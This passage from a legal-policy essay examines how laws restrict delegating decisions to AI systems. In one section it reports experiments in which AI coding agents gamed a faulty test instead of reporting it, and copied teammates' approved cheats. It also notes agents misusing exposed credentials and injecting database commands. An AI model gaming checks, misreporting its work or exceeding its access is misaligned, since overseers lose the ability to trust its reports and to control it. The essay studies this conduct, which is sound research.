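Courts benefit from this variety because judges who disagree expose weak points in the law and give higher courts a choice of answers. Kolt warns that legal doctrine could become "increasingly centralized and brittle" as AI agents take on more legal work. If most courts relied on one model, its misreading of a statute might look like settled law, because no court would have disagreed with it.

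### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

A government might try to restore that variety by using many AI agents instead of one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work if the agents can see one another's decisions. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as an agent.

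Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent would therefore fail the faulty test or report it, while a cheating agent would deliberately write code that produced the wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

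In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

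If AI agents decided benefit claims and could consult a file of approved decisions, a shortcut in that file might spread in the same way. One agent might refuse a claim without opening the medical report, and others might do the same because the refusal had been approved. This would matter even though no agent gained from it, and auditors looking for bribes would find none.

The analogy has limits. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also spread less when agents shared less. When new agents took over a new problem with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32%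 if it had not.

People imitate one another too, and Vaid draws on psychological research showing that they break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. An agency can't make its human staff forget what they saw their colleagues do, but it can give each AI agent only the file it needs, start a new session for every claim, and use models from several developers. With these precautions, it could have more independent decision-makers than an ordinary office, though its agents couldn't learn from one another's good ideas.

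### What administrative law would require

Legislatures have long faced the problem of giving power to bodies that know more than they do and may pursue other aims. Caputo draws on American administrative law for criteria on when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. The criteria come from four sets of rules:

- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of a power, and must speak very clearly if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance.
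- An agency must consider the whole record and give reasons, which courts check in what they call "hard look" review.
- Those reasons must be the true ones, and the agency can't invent better ones afterwards.
- People whom a new rule would affect must have a chance to comment on it first.

Caputo's examples are tasks inside AI companies, such as choosing which systems to test most thoroughly, and he calls the analysis preliminary. The first rule is also weak in practice, since the Supreme Court has struck down only two laws for giving the executive power without sufficient guidance, both in 1935.

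The criteria also apply to more ordinary decisions. Suppose a city has $3 million for emergency heating grants of $600, enough for 5,000 households. It could let an official, Nadia Brandt, decide who gets them, or use an AI system.

| Requirement | Nadia Brandt | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Clear purpose | The council tells her to help households that are about to lose their heating | The same instruction, with tests of how the system applies it to unusual households |
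| Major questions | The council decides whether tenants qualify | The council decides this, and also whether the city may switch to a different model |
| Reasons and record | She writes reasons, and a reviewer compares them with the file | The system writes reasons, and the city can also rerun the application with one fact changed |
| Public comment | Residents comment on her guidelines | Residents comment on the system's instructions and test results |

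The AI system's reasons are easier to test than Brandt's. If it refuses Tom Adeyemi because his income is too high, the city can lower the income in a copy of his application and see whether the answer changes. The city can also change only his name or neighbourhood, and if that changes the answer, the stated reason was false or incomplete. Nobody can do this reliably with Brandt, who would remember the first application. Posner and Saran's experiments used the same technique, changing how sympathetic a party seemed while keeping the law the same.

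Brandt is better at recognising a case her instructions did not foresee, because she can phone Adeyemi and ask why his bill doubled in January. The city could let the system make enquiries too, but the city would have to anticipate the need for them.

None of the criteria deals directly with scale. Suppose the system wrongly treats households with prepaid meters as unable to be in arrears, and refuses all 800 of them among 5,000 applicants. Its purpose was clear, each refusal came with the true reason, and residents had a chance to comment. The city therefore needs a further rule, such as holding back the first 100 decisions until an official has checked 30 of them at random. Since 16% of applicants are affected, the chance that at least one of those 30 has a prepaid meter is over 99%. The official must still know enough about prepaid meters to see that the refusal is wrong.

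## How laws restrict delegation, and what each kind misses

Few legislatures have written rules as detailed as one requiring spot checks on a city's heating grants. Most restrictions on delegating authority to AI systems bar software from holding a certain legal status or doing a certain job, let people object to a computer's decision, or make someone pay for harm the software causes. Some researchers also propose designing the software to obey the law. The United States and China have agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

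### Bans on AI personhood

Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". AI was only part of the motive. At hearings on a related bill, Representative Tammy Nichols talked about a tree that owns itself, an orangutan with personhood and a robot brothel.

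North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids a "governmental entity" from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather and plants. The ban applies to courts, legislatures and public bodies that make rules or decide disputes, but not to private companies.

Tennessee joined them in April 2026, and its code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) describes the bill's background, including robots given the title of chief executive and a candidate in Wyoming who tried to run an AI system for office. The new definition would not have stopped the best-known Wyoming candidate, Victor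 Miller, because he ran for mayor in his own name and only promised to obey a chatbot.

Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in June that he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

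These bans on AI personhood block only the fifth of the five steps, at which a system holds a power in its own name. The first four steps don't require personhood. Utah's ban, for example, took effect on 1 May 2024, the same day as a chapter of the Utah Code (2024) that lets companies make agreements with the state to use AI where a law would otherwise prevent it. Doctronic's prescription trial relies on such an agreement, and it doesn't conflict with the ban because approving a renewal doesn't make the software a person.

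Tony Rost argues in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the bans close the question of AI personhood too early. None of them has a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless legislators renewed it. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. He would also accept a provision requiring a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed.

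A sunset clause would do little harm, but a legislature can already repeal a mistaken ban by an ordinary vote, which is much easier than withdrawing personhood after granting it. Rost's criticism is more persuasive against bills in Ohio and Missouri that also declare AI systems "nonsentient", because lawmakers can keep legal powers away from software without ruling on whether it has experiences.

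Utah's ban also faces a court challenge. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, argues that the ban is vague and unconstitutional. It argues in part that the legislature took over a question that belongs to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026.

### Ohio's ban on AI managers

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems personhood. It would also bar them from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. AI systems could not own property, and whatever they earned or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* contains a similar ban on AI officers and directors.

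Ohio's wording would clearly void an appointment like SKAI's. But it would not stop a human manager from approving whatever the software proposes, since the human holds the job. The bill also requires owners to keep "proper oversight and control measures" over systems that could affect people's welfare or property, and failing to supervise a system could count as negligence. An injured person would still have to prove the manager's supervision was inadequate.

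The bill's liability rules need more work. One clause makes the "owner or user" who directed or employed the AI responsible for harm, even if someone misused it. The next makes developers liable only for defects or negligence. But the bill defines "owner" to include anyone who creates an AI system, so a developer that runs its own AI agent could fall under both.

The bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it at the last one, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025). It hasn't advanced since. Thad Claggett, who sponsored the bill and chairs the committee, said after the November 2026 election that none of the eight AI bills before the committee was ready for a vote. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reported that legislators had until mid-December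 to act.

### Jobs that only humans may hold

Older laws reserve some jobs for humans, usually because legislators were thinking about companies rather than computers. The Delaware Code requires each member of a corporation's board to be "a natural person". But the same section lets a corporation's founding charter give the board's powers to other "persons", a word that in Delaware law normally includes companies. A charter might therefore give those powers to an LLC managed by software. No known court ruling addresses such an arrangement.

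British law has been looser. The *Companies Act 2006* requires only one director to be a natural person, and the others can be companies. Parliament later added a section that would require every director to be human, but governments put off bringing it into force for years. The Law Society of Scotland notes that many other countries were already stricter. Software can't be a director under either rule because it is not a legal person. But under the looser rule, a company run by software could be a director as long as another director was human.

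A human director who only follows orders is a harder problem. British law treats a person whose instructions the board habitually follows as a "shadow director", who owes duties to the company. Software is not a person, so a board that always obeyed a chatbot would have no shadow director unless a court attributed its instructions to whoever controlled it.

Daeenabi, writing in the Hastings Law Journal, would drop the American requirement that directors be human and let companies choose AI directors as well as humans and organisations. Daeenabi argues that many of the reasons for the requirement are historical and that it fits poorly with American freedom of contract. The argument works for owners who risk only their own money, but it is weaker for employees and creditors, who did not agree to the arrangement and who benefit when a director has something to lose. Companies can also get most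 of the advantage by letting human directors consult AI.

A human-only rule also needs someone willing to enforce it, as SKAI's continued place on a Kazakh board shows.

Delaware has applied the same idea to medicine. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026), "a nonhuman entity, including an agent powered by artificial intelligence," cannot hold a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, or use titles such as "Doctor" or "RN". The governor signed the bill on 23 April, less than six weeks before the date on the state's draft for companies managed by AI agents.

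The bill's sponsor, Representative Cindy Romer, said that it "does not ban AI in healthcare" and ensures that patients know who is treating them and who is accountable, according to the Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026). Software can still question a patient and recommend a drug under a licensed doctor's name. Oregon has passed a similar law on nursing titles, the American College of Radiology reports. California's ban on falsely implying a healthcare licence has covered AI suppliers since January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

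Bans on AI systems using medical titles prevent deception, since a patient who reads "Dr." reasonably expects a human with medical training. But older laws against practising medicine without a licence do more to control who makes medical decisions. Doctronic's software needed no licence or title in Utah, but the company could have faced prosecution without an exemption from the laws on unlicensed practice.

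### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

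An organisation could try to avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this much harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated probabilities and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract.

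The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

Suppose 200 of a lender's loan applicants have low scores. If a clerk refuses all 200 without looking at anything else, the score has decided the outcome. If the clerk reads the files and lends to 80 of the applicants, the score is just one piece of evidence. The case is less clear if the clerk lends to five, because the court set no threshold and a high rate of agreement with the score can also mean that the score is accurate. Records of how long the clerk spent on each file would help to settle the matter, as they did in the reporting on Cigna.

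The SCHUFA ruling is the best existing tool against de facto delegation, because it can apply when an automated output determined the result, even if a person signed the decision. But Article 22 protects only individuals, so a firm that lost an Albanian tender could not use it, and it would not cover a board's vote on an investment. A person must also find out that a computer was involved before they can object. Even a successful objection may only lead to another review by someone with little time.

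Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, even if a person signed it. But the Act also relaxed the general limits on automated decisions, so most of them are now lawful. A claimant who proved that nobody had read the file would usually win a human review rather than a ruling that the system was illegal.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that build and use AI systems, whether or not anyone objects. Article 14 requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that humans can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

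High-risk uses include deciding eligibility for public benefits, scoring people's credit, screening job applicants and helping courts apply the law. The duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is better than a rule that only requires a signature, because it covers the information and power a reviewer needs. But it doesn't require organisations to show that their reviewers catch errors, and a reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still give in to it. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out most decisions about running a company.

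American states have taken a narrower approach. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted at least six new laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, in Republican states such as Iowa and Democratic ones such as Washington. Over the same period, broad laws against discrimination by algorithms almost completely collapsed. Colorado, which had passed the first such law in 2024, replaced it with a narrower one on important automated decisions.

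### Liability and the supplier's contract

Liability rules let people delegate whatever they like but make them pay for any harm that results. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It could impose civil and criminal liability on companies that build or run AI agents when the agents hack into other people's systems, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

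The bill responds to a weakness in existing law. The main federal hacking statute requires intentional access without authorisation, and a company can argue that it didn't know what its AI agent was doing. This matters now because OpenAI has told dozens of outside organisations about unwanted activity by its agents, including using exposed credentials and injecting commands into databases. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing OpenAI under California's computer access law. OpenAI is contesting the case, citing its published technical report and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

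A law against hacking would not cover most delegated decisions. For example, the AI agent that rejected David Osei's application for a flat used only the systems the letting agency had connected it to.

Some suppliers are using contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. These terms don't bind an outsider like Osei, who never signed them. But suppose a court orders the agency, Northgate, to pay him $50,000 for an error that came entirely from the model. If the supplier's terms hold up, Northgate must bear the whole loss. The supplier would then have little financial reason to fix the fault, even though it could do so for all its customers at once.

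Suppliers may not always escape liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that a company selling AI hiring software can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. If this theory succeeds, Osei could sue the supplier directly, whatever contract Northgate had signed.

Liability works best for losses that money can repair. Compensation can replace spoiled food, if the company has enough assets, but it can't return the years that a parent spent without custody of a child. Liability also depends on the injured person being able to find the cause and afford to sue.

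### Software that obeys the law

Developers could also build restrictions into the AI system itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules and use legal methods and concepts. In the simplest approach, a system would follow the rules that apply to a human doing the same task, whether or not those rules legally apply to software. For example, an AI agent selling a product would refuse to make fraudulent claims, and one building a website would respect copyright.

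Rules don't cover every situation, so the survey also discusses how systems could use judges' methods of interpretation. A system might compare a new case with earlier decisions, or apply the established principles courts use to interpret unclear statutes. Separate research uses legal ideas such as agency as models for building trustworthy systems.

Developers might use these methods to build software that refuses a leader's unlawful orders, which human-only rules cannot do. But a leader who could replace that software with a more obedient system would escape the restriction.

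Designers would first have to choose which law the system obeys. If a user in Texas employs an AI agent on a server in Ireland to sell to a customer in Germany, three sets of rules could apply. Utah, for example, permits Doctronic's software to authorise prescription renewals that federal law technically doesn't allow. A system that strictly obeyed every applicable law might refuse to do the job Utah approved it for.

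Some researchers want to change the law so that AI systems have legal duties of their own. This might conflict with personhood bans. Utah's ban defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of a person, so a court there might refuse to recognise a duty that belonged to the software. Training a system to behave as if it had the duty avoids this conflict.

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" and say that it can't replace regulation of the people and companies behind AI. Many bad decisions are legal. A trustee's software, for example, could comply with every rule and still choose the wrong child to help. And if a government passed an unjust law, a system that obeys every valid statute would obey that one too.

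### Human control of nuclear weapons

A few decisions may be too dangerous to delegate however well the software performs. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

A false alarm in September 1983 illustrates the reason. A Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. It had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An automatic response to the same signal could have started a nuclear war. A mistake of that size would leave no chance to appeal or pay compensation, though one success doesn't show that humans are generally more reliable.

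The statement is not a treaty, has no inspections or penalties, and covers two of the nine nuclear-armed states. It also applies only to the decision to use the weapons, so AI systems could still detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. A president might have a few minutes to decide, based on a warning that nobody could check in time. The president would formally control the decision, but the AI systems would already have made most of the judgments behind it. A stronger commitment would also cover the warning systems, for example by requiring confirmation from sensors that use different software.

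### What restrictions cost

Keeping a human in charge takes time. If doctors spent ten minutes checking each of 20,000 prescription renewals a year, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two full-time doctors. In a state with too few doctors, they would have to take some of those hours from other patients. A rule requiring human review of every renewal could therefore reduce access to care, even if it prevented some errors. This is a good reason to reserve full review for riskier drugs and new systems, but a weak reason to end full review before a trial has measured the risk.

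Restrictions can also lead companies to register elsewhere. American courts usually decide who may manage a company under the law of the state where it is registered. If both Ohio's ban and Delaware's draft became law, the owner of an Ohio warehouse might register an AI-managed company in Delaware and argue that Ohio could not void the AI agent's appointment. Alexander and colleagues expect such conflicts to multiply as jurisdictions classify AI systems differently. Ohio could still require the warehouse to have a human on duty who can turn the cooling back on.

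States also face federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". Twenty-nine states had passed AI laws in 2026 by July, down from 39 by the same point in 2025. But Brennen found no simple pattern linking the federal pressure to which states held back.

### Five cases against six restrictions

The table treats each kind of restriction as if it applied where the case arises. The Delaware company is one in the proposed trial, and Doctronic is in the phase when renewals go out before a doctor reviews them. In the unread sign-off, an official approves benefit refusals drafted by software without reading them, and no statute authorises automation.

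| Restriction | Abu Dhabi will | SKAI | Delaware AI company | Doctronic | Unread sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood ban | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Human-only role | Allowed | Blocked | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Right against automated decisions | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Liability rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
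| Legal alignment | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A personhood ban would apply to SKAI only if casting a director's vote counts as holding a person's rights. A system trained to follow Kazakh company law should arguably decline to vote. A rule about directors would not affect the Delaware company, because it has no board. Ohio's ban on AI managers would affect it if the ban applied to companies from other states. Delaware's ban on granting professional licenses to software would not stop Doctronic, although ordinary rules against unlicensed practice might.

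The GDPR generally doesn't cover private household activity, which probably includes a guardian asking ChatGPT about a school. The GDPR does cover OpenAI, but nobody has tested whether a chatbot's answer could count as a decision under the SCHUFA ruling if a guardian always followed it. Doctronic's patients could explicitly consent to an automated renewal and ask for a doctor. The benefit claimants had no such choice, so Article 22 should protect them if they can prove that the official relied on the software's draft.
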